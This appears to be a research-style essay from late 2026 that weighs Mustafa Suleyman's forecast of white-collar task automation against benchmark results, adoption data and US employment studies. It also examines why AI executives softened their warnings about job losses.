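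Checking matters so much to the forecast because it uses up some of the time AI saves. Suppose a report takes an analyst an hour to write and 15 minutes to check. If the analyst checks every AI draft and rewrites the bad ones from scratch, AI saves time if more than a quarter of its drafts are good. If half are good, the average report takes 45 minutes instead of 60.

If the firm stops checking, it saves 15 minutes on every report, but a bad report that reaches a client takes ten hours longer to fix than one the analyst catches. Skipping the check saves time overall only if fewer than one report in 40 is bad, so the AI has to succeed more than 97.5% of the time.

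The figures are invented, but the gap between them will be wide wherever an unnoticed mistake is expensive. If AI scores between 25% and 97.5%, this firm does best by using it and having the analyst check its work, which is augmentation. The best scores on the Remote Labor Index, ORGWorld and the tests in the table all lie in that range. A rational employer could therefore use AI for most tasks and fully automate very few of them.

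### How much work do people hand over?

By September, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Much of that work may be extra experiments that nobody would have had time to run before, so the figure doesn't mean that AI did three-quarters of the researchers' former jobs. It also doesn't show how much of the agents' work people had to check or correct.

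OpenAI's researchers know the tools unusually well because their company makes them. The software company in the programming studies described earlier was also unusual, because it put no limit on spending. Results at such companies are better evidence of what will be possible elsewhere than of what is normal now.

Figures for everybody else track adoption, which is a looser measure of automation. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. That is fast growth, but a lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up one email every morning counts as a near-daily user, even though almost none of the lawyer's work is automated. Microsoft's 30 million paid Copilot seats in July equaled about 7% of the office subscriptions it had reported in January.

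Freelance work is a useful place to look for tasks moving from people to AI, because a client can make the switch without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do. Demand was shifting as the use of AI grew, and clients were combining skills in new ways. Projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours, so some clients were evidently paying people to work with AI. Also in November 2026, Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

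Possible reasons for that include habit and the difficulty of knowing beforehand which projects belong to the 41.3%. A client who guesses wrong loses time and still needs a freelancer. Whatever the reason, seats, days of use and project budgets do not measure how many tasks AI does from start to finish, which is the number the forecast depends on.

### The forecast after ten months

Suleyman's claim about ability has held up better than his claim about automation. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he wrote that it was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. That standard is very close to what Suleyman told the Financial Times to expect. Mollick thought that important gaps remained but were harder to describe because they were no longer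 a matter of simple errors.

AI seems almost able to do what the weaker version of the claim describes, which is to reach a professional standard on most tasks. It scores above 60% on the tests closest to the work of all four professions Suleyman named, and the best score on the freelance projects rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. It would be surprising if that score were still below 50% in August 2027. His stronger phrase, "most, if not all", is harder to defend while Epoch can find a set of everyday tasks on which every leading model falls short.

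In February 2026, the same month as Suleyman's forecast, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do parts of Ho's own job, and it failed at every one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives Ho's estimates of when it would succeed. Ho put the chance that AI could rebuild an interactive web tool for an economic model at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. For analysing data and writing a publishable article about it, the chances were 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by about the end of 2028.

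Both 50% dates fall after the end of Suleyman's forecast period, even though Ho used a lenient definition of a "first try" that could include two rounds of comments from colleagues. Ho may prove too cautious, given how much the models improved by November. But Suleyman's timetable was clearly aggressive even compared with that of Ho, who expected AI to manage all of these tasks by 2030.

The claim about automation looks much weaker. None of the figures on real use comes close to showing that offices have handed most of their tasks to AI. For the forecast to come true, an ordinary law firm or accounts department would have to go from occasional help to full automation of most computer tasks by 11 August 2027, a little over eight months away. It would also have to stop checking the results, and few of the success rates so far are high enough for that.

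On this evidence, AI probably won't automate white-collar work as a whole within the forecast period, though it may automate the work of some teams of programmers and AI researchers. It has a good chance of being able to do white-collar tasks with a clear brief by then. When Suleyman restated his prediction in December, he predicted only how well the models would perform, which is the part the tests support.

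## What has happened to white-collar employment?

By late 2026 AI had not caused any large fall in American white-collar employment. The clearest change is that people in their early twenties are getting fewer jobs in the occupations where AI can do the most. AI is probably part of the reason, but economists disagree about how large a part. Nearly all the good evidence comes from the United States.

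Employment figures can be used to test the forecast about jobs that reporters attributed to Suleyman. They are a poor test of what he said about tasks, because a profession can add jobs even when AI takes over most of its tasks.

### What economists knew in June

When Suleyman spoke to Patel, the most reassuring evidence came from the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale. In October 2025 its researchers had compared the mix of occupations in the American workforce in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with the mix 33 months later. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations would have fallen. Writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, they said the labour market was broadly stable.

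This method can detect a large shock but is poor at detecting a small one. If an accounting firm keeps its 90 experienced accountants but doesn't hire its usual few graduates, the national mix of occupations hardly changes. The 33 months also ended in August 2025, before most offices had tried AI agents.

The University of Maryland and LinkUp, a company that collects job advertisements, studied 155 million American postings going back to 2018. According to 凤凰网, they found no evidence up to the end of 2025 that AI had reduced overall demand for staff. The share of postings aimed at new graduates rose from 11.7% in late 2022 to 12.6% three years later. In mathematical and computing occupations, employers posted 55% more graduate jobs than at the start of 2018.

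That last comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because graduate postings in computing would still be 55% above their 2018 level if they had doubled by 2022 and then fallen by more than a fifth. Postings also don't measure hiring, since a company can advertise a junior post and give it to someone with five years' experience.

The most quoted figure came from Goldman Sachs. In the bank's *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), published in April, economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had reduced monthly payroll growth by about 16,000 over the previous year. That total includes jobs employers never created as well as jobs they cut. 华尔街见闻 made a stronger claim, reporting the figure as a net 16,000 jobs that AI eliminates each month.

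Peng combined two scores for each occupation. One measures how easily AI could displace the people in it, and the other measures how much of the work would still need human judgment or social skill. Peng estimated that AI had added about 9,000 jobs a month where it helped people, which implies that it had removed about 25,000 a month where it replaced them. On net, this raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

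Peng thought even that was probably too high, because the estimate doesn't fully count the people hired to build data centres or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. Goldman put the data-centre jobs at 200,000 since 2022, according to 华尔街见闻, or roughly 4,000 a month over four years. The estimate also depends heavily on the scores. If insurance clerks were losing work for some other reason, this kind of comparison could easily count those losses as caused by AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* that Goldman's figure had fallen to about 11,000 a month by 1 June, though the bank expected the damage to get worse.

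### The economy in the autumn

The American unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026 and had been below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that employers unexpectedly cut 23,000 jobs in July, but one month of losses is weak evidence about AI's effect on employment.

Official statistics don't provide a reliable monthly count of jobs in the four professions Suleyman named. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll figures, which Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) covers, are grouped by industry, so an accountant at a hospital counts towards health care and a receptionist at a law firm towards legal services. The government's household survey records people's occupations, but it reaches too few project managers for one month's change to mean much.

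Researchers at the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, have used official data to look for effects that the national totals hide. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026), of the Cleveland bank, tracked people moving in and out of unemployment and found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but those who were unemployed were taking longer to find new ones.

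Hiring has also slowed in occupations less exposed to AI. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that workers in these occupations accounted for roughly half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023, and they call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one. Something other than AI was presumably making it harder for plumbers and nurses to find work, and it may well have affected accountants too.

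AI might also affect pay before it affects jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measured exposure by what people use Anthropic's Claude for, rather than by what AI could do in theory. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

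However, low-paid workers bore most of the loss, and there was no significant effect on the highest earners, such as lawyers. Low-paid Americans had also had unusually large pay rises after the pandemic, so some slowdown was likely with or without AI. Since each occupation's average covers all ages, the method could miss a fall in employment that affected only the youngest workers.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

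The best evidence of harm comes from ADP, a payroll company that serves roughly one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's monthly records up to September 2025 to compare employment by workers' age and their occupation's exposure to AI, allowing for shocks that hit a whole company at once. After generative AI spread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers in the same exposed occupations held steady.

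A relative decline of 16% is measured against the change in other jobs, so it doesn't mean that one in six young office workers lost a job. The figure would be 16% if, for example, the number of young people in exposed jobs fell by 6% while the number in other jobs rose by 12%.

Several details fit the idea that AI is responsible. The falls were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms, and again when they excluded occupations that people can do from home.

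In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"* that the gap for young workers had kept widening through the middle of the year, but that they did not see widespread job displacement across the economy. The monthly dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) runs with ADP shows the same contrast between young workers in exposed occupations and everyone else, with only small changes in total employment.

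The study's main weakness is that it doesn't identify which employers had adopted AI. It relies on exposure scores, which can differ greatly from actual use. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites research on Claude which found that AI could in theory do 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but that only 33% showed meaningful use.

### Interest rates and over-hiring

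Critics have offered other explanations for the fall. Fortune (2026) lists over-hiring by technology companies, remote work, the aftermath of the pandemic and interest rates, which economists at Google blamed. Slok added that young people always struggle when companies neither hire nor fire much.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) made the most specific objection. Using the same definition of exposure as the Stanford study, they found that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release at the end of November, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. They argue that the later fall in employment was the delayed result of a hiring freeze that had already begun.

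They also point out that the number of workers in a narrow age group depends heavily on recent hiring. Suppose a company has 40 employees aged 22 to 25. Each year ten of them turn 26 and leave the group, and ten new graduates join it. If the company stops hiring graduates for one year, the group shrinks by 25%, to 30, although nobody has been dismissed. The number of older staff barely changes. A brief hiring freeze with an ordinary cause could therefore look like the effect of a technology that harms only young workers.

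This objection is serious for the early results but weaker for the recent ones. Everybody who was between 22 and 25 in the spring of 2022 had left the age group by the spring of 2026. A hiring freeze in 2022 can't alone explain why the group was still shrinking in relative terms four years later. Something must have kept hiring low, whether AI, high borrowing costs or employers' caution.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that interest rates affect employment in general but are not a good explanation for such a disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their method compares occupations within the same firm, so it cancels out the effect of interest rates if expensive credit makes a bank cut all its recruitment by a tenth. It does not cancel out the effect if the bank postpones software projects and hires fewer junior programmers but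 keeps hiring cashiers. Interest rates could therefore still explain some of the gap.

Over-hiring is a plausible cause in technology companies, many of which recruited too many people in 2021 and 2022. It is a less plausible cause in the rest of the economy, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern.

Layoffs don't explain much of the fall either. The Dallas Fed traced it mainly to a drop in the number of young people who go straight into exposed jobs from outside the workforce. Layoff figures don't include someone who finishes a degree and isn't hired as a junior analyst, because that person hasn't lost a job.

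### The graduates of 2026

Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates could face the highest unemployment among new graduates in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined this using the government's household survey, focusing on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is normally nearly two percentage points higher in summer, so the paper compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the four previous years.

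Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment. It also hadn't risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want work but aren't looking for it. Including graduates in that group raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026.

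Their comparison is better at detecting a sudden change than a gradual one. If AI had reduced graduate hiring a little every year since 2023, the earlier summers would already reflect part of the reduction. A household survey also includes few people in such a narrow group, so a moderate rise is easy to miss.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, has more worrying results. Among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment was initially down by five percentage points and earnings were down by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. These subjects probably include computer science, so the slump in technology hiring may account for some of these declines.

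The move into lower-paying industries suggests how all these findings could be true at once. A computer science graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop counts as employed in the household survey, but is missing from the payroll records of programmers and earns less than expected. Unemployment among graduates can therefore look normal while the jobs they trained for get scarcer.

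Job postings fluctuate too much to settle the matter. In September 2026, Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) showed postings 29% lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, compared with 40% lower in July. AI's effect on hiring is unlikely to have weakened by about a quarter in two months while the models were improving quickly.

### Companies that spend heavily on AI

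Kharazian and colleagues had a record of which companies paid for AI, which the payroll study lacked. They matched payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business cards and bills, to Revelio Labs' employment records, which come from people's online professional profiles. The data covered 21,559 American companies from January 2021 to February 2026.

They counted a company as an AI adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They ranked adopters by spending per employee over those months and called the top third heavy spenders. To estimate the effect of adoption, they compared each adopter with companies that had not yet started but would later spend at a similar rate.

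| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median growth in staff over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | None or too little to count | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Staff over the next two years, compared with later adopters | Not applicable | 0.6% fewer (not significant) | 10.2% more |

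Entry-level headcount at the companies that spent heavily on AI rose even more, by 12%. If companies were buying AI mainly to cut staff, we would expect the biggest buyers to shrink, but these grew.

Showing that AI made them grow is much harder. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with fewer than a tenth of the companies that never adopted AI. A start-up that has just raised $5 million will probably buy AI tools and hire people in the same few months because it has the money to do both. Comparing early adopters with later ones solves this problem only if the date of adoption is unrelated to a company's growth plans. Heavy spenders' staff numbers already differed measurably from the comparison group's in three of the 11 months before adoption that Kharazian and colleagues checked, which is more than chance alone would usually produce.

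The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. By their 24th month of using AI, heavy spenders were about 57% larger than the comparison group, although few companies had used it for that long and the estimate is imprecise. For a company of 27 people, that is about 15 extra employees, who would cost roughly $1.9 million a year at the heavy spenders' average salary. Such a company started out spending about $900 a month on AI. It seems more likely that the company was already about to grow than that this spending led it to hire 15 more people.

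When Kharazian and colleagues divided the companies by sector, the growth was statistically significant only in information, which includes software, internet and media firms. In finance and insurance, the estimate for heavy spenders was slightly negative but not significant.

This study comes closest to covering the professions in Suleyman's forecast. Heavy spenders had 4.6% more finance staff and 5.7% more marketing staff than the comparison group, though both differences were only marginally significant. They had essentially the same number of people with law degrees. The study found no sign that companies were cutting the professionals he named. But "heavy" spending meant about $34 per employee a month, which is far too little to test what happens when AI does most of the work. The software company in the programming study described earlier was spending $856 per developer on one tool.

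Even if AI did cause the growth, total employment might not have risen. If a marketing agency uses AI to win clients from a rival, the agency will hire and the rival will cut back, but only the agency appears among the heavy spenders. The study also leaves out freelancers, because it counts only employees. Kharazian and colleagues mention earlier work by their co-author Stevens, which found that companies that had relied on freelance marketplaces later spent less on them and more on AI. For each dollar these companies cut from freelance spending, they spent only about three cents more on AI.

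Very small companies show a similar pattern. The payroll firm Gusto found that, among 2,262 of its customers, those using AI added about 7% more staff in their first year of using it than non-users did, according to Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026). This comparison has the same problem, because the owner of a growing café is more likely to try new software than the owner of a failing one.

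### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Angelo cites its figure of about 55,000 AI-related cuts in 2025. From January to November 2026 there were 142,393 such cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the firm's figures. That was 160% more than in the same months of 2025, and 21% of all announced cuts.

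That is about 13,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). More than half of that fall came from government, which had cut unusually deeply the year before. Excluding government, announced cuts fell by nearly a quarter. In technology, they rose by 16%.

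The monthly count of AI cuts is erratic. It reached 20,992 in November, more than 16 times October's figure. Much of the jump may come from Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, which announced that month that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Its industry led the November count with 16,807 cuts, and in its home state, Ohio, cuts rose from 1,380 a year earlier to 15,790. If Procter & Gamble does account for most of the jump, many of November's "AI layoffs" are jobs in making and shipping goods that will be cut over several years, not white-collar jobs that ended in November.

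A company's stated reason for cutting jobs is weak evidence of the actual cause, even when they are office jobs. An employer that hired too many people or lost customers would rather tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argued that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, which gives him a reason to prefer that explanation. Till von Wachter, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Fortune that AI's part in layoffs had been "notoriously hard to pin down".

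AI can also cause layoffs without doing anybody's work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the counts, said that companies were moving money from pay to computing power, according to 华尔街见闻. If a company dismisses 100 people to pay for servers, AI is a cause of the layoffs, but nobody has shown that it can do their work. The same article says that about half the companies that had blamed AI for cuts in customer service were planning to hire people again because the automation wasn't good enough.

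One sensible check on an employer that blames AI for job cuts is whether it can say which work has changed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) attributes this advice to Challenger's firm and to Lightcast, a labour-data company. For example, if a bank said its software now reconciles 40,000 payments a day without staff, someone could verify that, whereas a statement that AI is transforming its business would be too vague to check.

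Employers can also leave AI out when they explain layoffs. Microsoft laid off 15,000 people in 2025 and did not cite AI as a reason, according to Angelo. In a memo that July, Nadella wrote only that the company must "reimagine our mission for a new era". Microsoft sells AI software, so it had more to gain than almost anyone from showing that AI could replace office workers. It may have left AI out because AI wasn't doing those people's jobs, or because it thought that citing AI would look bad. The Challenger count can therefore be too low as well as too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

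### What chief executives expect

In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, 99% of chief executives expected AI to lead to at least some reduction in headcount within two years. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) described these reductions as layoffs, but a company can also reduce headcount by not replacing people who leave. "At least some" would also include a company with 10,000 employees that expected to lose only five.

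Mercer asked 825 senior executives what they expected to happen, and their answers are not evidence of what has happened. These expectations may still affect hiring, because an employer who expects to need fewer people in 2028 has a reason to hire fewer now. That would produce the pattern in the payroll data, in which fewer young people are hired and experienced staff are unaffected, even where AI can't yet do the work. But according to Blumenfeld, employers' announced hiring plans for 2026 were 36% higher than in the previous year, which suggests that these expectations had not stopped companies in general from recruiting.

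### How large an effect could the figures hide?

The figures rule out job losses on the scale people feared in 2025. U.S. unemployment was 4.1%, far below the 10–20% in Amodei's warning, and Altman had conceded in May that he had expected more damage by then. Payroll records covering millions of people also rule out the possibility that AI had already displaced a large share of experienced office workers.

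They can't rule out an effect of the size Goldman estimated, because a change of 0.1 percentage points in unemployment is smaller than the normal sampling error in the official monthly rate. They also can't rule out a severe effect on a small group. If, hypothetically, young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, a 16% fall in their jobs would reduce total employment by only about 0.3%.

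Employment might also have held up because few companies were using AI seriously. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used it in any part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, though these firms tended to be larger and employed 32% of workers. Surveys of executives give much higher figures, 69% and 78%, which probably include companies where a few people use a chatbot. If the Census figure is closer to the truth, steady employment over the past few years is weak evidence about what will happen when most firms adopt AI.

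The studies are also limited by when their data end. Kharazian and colleagues' data end in February 2026, the Stanford payroll data in the middle of that year, and Fairlie and Wu's in August, all before Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November. If a firm responded to that model by cancelling next year's graduate intake, nobody would lose a job this winter. The drop in hiring would start to show in payroll records in the summer of 2027, about when the 18 months in Suleyman's forecast end.

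## Why did the message change?

No single cause explains why all three men changed their message. Altman said the job losses he expected had not appeared, which fits his case well but not Suleyman's. Public anger is the most likely influence at Microsoft, though it is hard to separate from the company's business interests. The planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic explain less than reporters suggested, because Anthropic kept warning about jobs while it prepared to sell shares.

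The dates are especially useful in Suleyman's case because anything equally true in February can't by itself explain why he sounded milder in June.

### The missing job losses

If the evidence changed executives' minds, we would expect those who forecast losses by 2026 to revise their forecasts and those with later deadlines to wait. Altman, whose error was mainly about timing, fits this pattern. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, noted that Yale's Budget Lab had also found no significant change in how long people in exposed jobs stayed unemployed.

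Chief executives in other industries had also become less likely to expect job cuts from AI. *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (Bindley, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon in which the share of chief executives who expected their AI investments to lead to significant cuts in headcount fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. They were answering a survey rather than addressing an angry public or courting shareholders, so experience is a more natural explanation for the change than public relations.

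Part of that experience was learning how slow and expensive AI can be to install. In another survey Bindley cites, about a fifth of American business leaders said the reports they received on AI projects made them look better than they were. 华尔街见闻 quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that computing on certain projects cost far more than the employees. It also reports that Uber and Microsoft had begun to restrict their engineers' access to some AI tools because the budgets were running out too fast.

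Evidence of this sort could have given Suleyman a reason to doubt his February forecast, since it concerns how quickly offices adopt AI, but he dismissed it. On Decoder, when Patel brought up Uber's overspending, Suleyman answered that some companies had set the wrong budgets and that "the value from where I'm sitting is incredible". The employment figures gave him no reason to revise the forecast either, because they count jobs rather than tasks and the period he had forecast was still eight months away.

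### The backlash

If public anger was the cause, we would expect leaders to change how they talked more than what they predicted. The anger would also have to come first, and it did, by months. Several candidates won American elections in November 2025 after campaigning against the energy that data centres use. The next month, as *Microsoft’s Nadella* (2025) reports, Nadella said the industry "needs to earn the social permission to consume energy". In January Microsoft promised that its data centres wouldn't raise residents' electricity rates. So the company was already worried about public consent when Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most office tasks.

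By June, critics of data centres were complaining about jobs as well as electricity. Nadella answered them in his keynote at Build on 2 June, according to *Amid Data Center Backlash, Microsoft CEO Tries to Reassure Communities* (2026), which lists AI's effect on jobs among their grievances. It also mentions a recent Gallup poll in which more people said they would rather live near a nuclear reactor than a data centre.

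Dellinger cites an NBC poll in which 26% of people viewed AI positively and nearly twice as many viewed it negatively. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, also cited by Dellinger, more than half of Americans were concerned that AI would put someone in their household out of work. Dellinger wrote eight days after Suleyman's interview and doesn't date either poll, so Gallup's poll is more reliable evidence of what executives knew before the interview. But Patel could already point to evidence of AI's unpopularity during the interview, including booed graduation speakers, bans on data centres and polls in which young people who used AI more disliked it more.

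Executives may have been slow to notice the public's doubts about AI because their peers were so enthusiastic. In a poll by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley that Bindley reported in July, 77% of technology founders wanted America to accelerate AI as fast as possible, compared with about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats.

The clearest sign that the reception of the warnings helped change the message comes from OpenAI. In 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said it was important to "really be straight up" about the groups AI might displace. By June 2026, Dellinger reports, he was saying that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing such ideas had consequences. He wanted the industry to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. Lehane was objecting to the effect of the warnings, not their accuracy.

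Patel told Suleyman that the whole industry had gone "all in" on replacing jobs while asking for enormous resources, then softened its message after political pushback. He asked whether the pushback had changed how Suleyman was talking. Suleyman replied that what he thought and believed had not changed in six months. That doesn't answer Patel's question or rule out his suspicion, because someone can keep the same beliefs and still choose gentler words for a frightened audience.

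Suleyman clearly thinks wording matters. Earlier in the conversation he had said that "the singularity" and "the job apocalypse" were "not helpful framings", because they were poorly defined and people often presented them as inevitable, like a grey cloud overhead. He didn't include his own forecast among the examples, but a lawyer who reads that AI will fully automate most legal tasks within 18 months, with nothing about what lawyers will do afterwards, could reasonably find it just as bleak and inevitable.

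He also said the backlash was healthy, because when people protest and others change course in response, that is "the process working as intended". By that standard, he could have admitted without embarrassment that he had softened his language.

### Nadella and social permission

Nadella connected the two subjects much more openly. About two weeks after Suleyman's interview, he said in The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* that "you can't say, hey, all white-collar jobs are gone", add that AI might be a weapon, and then use all the power for data centres. He wanted employers to think about "reorganizing the jobs" instead of eliminating them, though he accepted this would involve "a lot of displacement". He said companies had to earn "social permission" by making sure people had economic opportunity, and that a better story would not be enough.

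In The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build*, Nadella compares the danger to the anger that followed globalisation, when whole communities lost out. By late July he was blaming the industry's language. "We have already lost people's trust in the way we have talked about AI," he said on a podcast, according to Business Today (2026). He asked why workers who keep hearing that their jobs will disappear would want AI companies to succeed.

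These remarks are the best evidence that public anger shaped Microsoft's message, although most of them came after Suleyman spoke. Nadella had already raised the idea of social permission, since Patel quoted him on it during the June interview. Nobody has shown that Nadella asked Suleyman to tone anything down.

Nadella had business reasons for saying this. Microsoft had fallen behind in building its own AI systems, and by June it was selling cheaper models and considering whether to host a version of DeepSeek, a low-cost Chinese model. The Wall Street Journal presents his criticism as part of an effort to take on OpenAI and Anthropic, though he named neither. If Microsoft wanted customers to see it as the calm alternative to companies that predict mass unemployment, the startling forecast from its own head of AI made that harder.

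### Microsoft's customers

Suleyman told Patel that 493 of the 500 largest companies store and process most of their data on Microsoft's systems. Those companies employ many of the people his forecast was about. Microsoft sells its office software by the seat, so a customer that cuts 1,000 office staff needs 1,000 fewer licences. This gives Microsoft a good reason to describe AI as something that helps employees.

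But Microsoft also has an incentive to predict automation, because a finance director who has to justify the price of Copilot may be more interested in software that does the accountant's work than in software that makes that work more pleasant. Microsoft already had both incentives in February. Suleyman also had something to promote both times. He was promoting his plan to build new models in February, and he gave the June interview in the week of Build, when he had seven of them to promote.

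Build gave Microsoft a new reason to talk about how people and AI would work together. *Microsoft seeks to be AI's center of gravity again* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Nadella opened the event by proclaiming a "new paradigm", by which he meant AI agents. His suggestion that companies treat agents like human employees sounds awkward beside Suleyman's reassurance, as Windows Central noted.

Nadella was making a less dramatic point about control when he compared AI agents to employees. He said agents need identities, policies and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Says AI Agents Should Be Managed Like Employees*. Companies already do something similar for a new accountant, who gets a login and can open the ledger but not the chief executive's email. The comparison is also about a Microsoft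 product, Agent 365, which gives agents their own identities in a company's systems. It went on general release at Build, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Build 2026*.

Nadella said in a podcast, summarised in Particle.news' *Nadella Says AI Agents Must Be Managed Like Employees*, that he often runs about 100 coding agents at once and finds the mental load of managing them very high. That fits his talk of reorganising jobs, since somebody has to supervise the agents. The idea is still unsettling, though, because an employer who hears that one person can direct 100 agents may wonder how many people the department needs.

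The gentler message about jobs didn't include a promise that Microsoft would keep its own staff. In July the company announced almost 5,000 job cuts, Tech Brew reported. The cuts don't show that AI was doing those people's work.

### The planned listings

By late May, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public within the year, each at a valuation of about $1 trillion. OpenAI hoped to raise at least $60 billion, according to 华尔街见闻, and Anthropic had confidentially filed the document that American regulators require before a listing.

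Bob Hutchins, an AI strategy adviser quoted in the same article, argues that the audience changed. In 2025 chief executives were talking to the technology press, which liked bold claims, but in 2026 they were talking to bankers, small investors and a fed-up public. A company can't ask those people for money while predicting social collapse, he says. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) also noted that the softer talk came just before the expected listings.

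The timing fits this explanation for OpenAI, but Anthropic faced the same pressure and kept issuing warnings. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that in the week Altman spoke in Sydney, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". Amodei's essay on lasting job loss followed in June, and the company's scenarios for the job market, which Jassem covered, came out in September. This suggests that Anthropic's leaders did not think such warnings would spoil the sale.

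Hutchins's point about audiences fits Amodei's one cheerful appearance, beside a banker at a briefing on financial services, but not Suleyman, whose company has been publicly traded since 1986. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and would gain from its successful listing, but that is an indirect motive for one answer on a podcast, especially when Nadella was about to criticise the leading AI companies in public.

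It is unclear whether investors dislike forecasts of job losses. Software that replaces a $60,000 salary can sell for much more than software that saves an employee an hour a week. A fund manager might therefore see replacing office workers as the best reason to buy shares, even if a small investor with an office job might find the idea horrible.

### Was the alarm marketing as well?

Some critics distrust both messages. The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job* argues that the warnings made AI sound powerful enough to threaten people's livelihoods and gave companies an excuse for layoffs that were really about spending. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, admitted that capital expenditure, not gains from AI, had driven Meta's cuts. On this view, the new optimism helps the share sales. Davis had attributed Suleyman's forecast to the "AI hype train" in the UTS post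 in May, before the reassurances began.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Axios quotes, adds that such forecasts can help bring about what they predict. When an executive says that everyone will use AI for everything, he is trying to get people to make that happen. If an accounting firm believes Suleyman's forecast, it will buy AI sooner and then automate more of its work than it otherwise would have.

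This is a good reason to ask both optimists and pessimists for evidence, but it helps much less in explaining why the message changed in May, because it would fit any message. If Altman had said he now expected worse job losses than before, the same critics could have called that marketing too.

Some of the warnings were also a poor way to sell AI. In 2023 Altman told The Atlantic that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", and complained that many people in AI pretended it would only be a supplement. When Amodei gave his warning in 2025, he also proposed taxing the revenue of AI companies, including his own.

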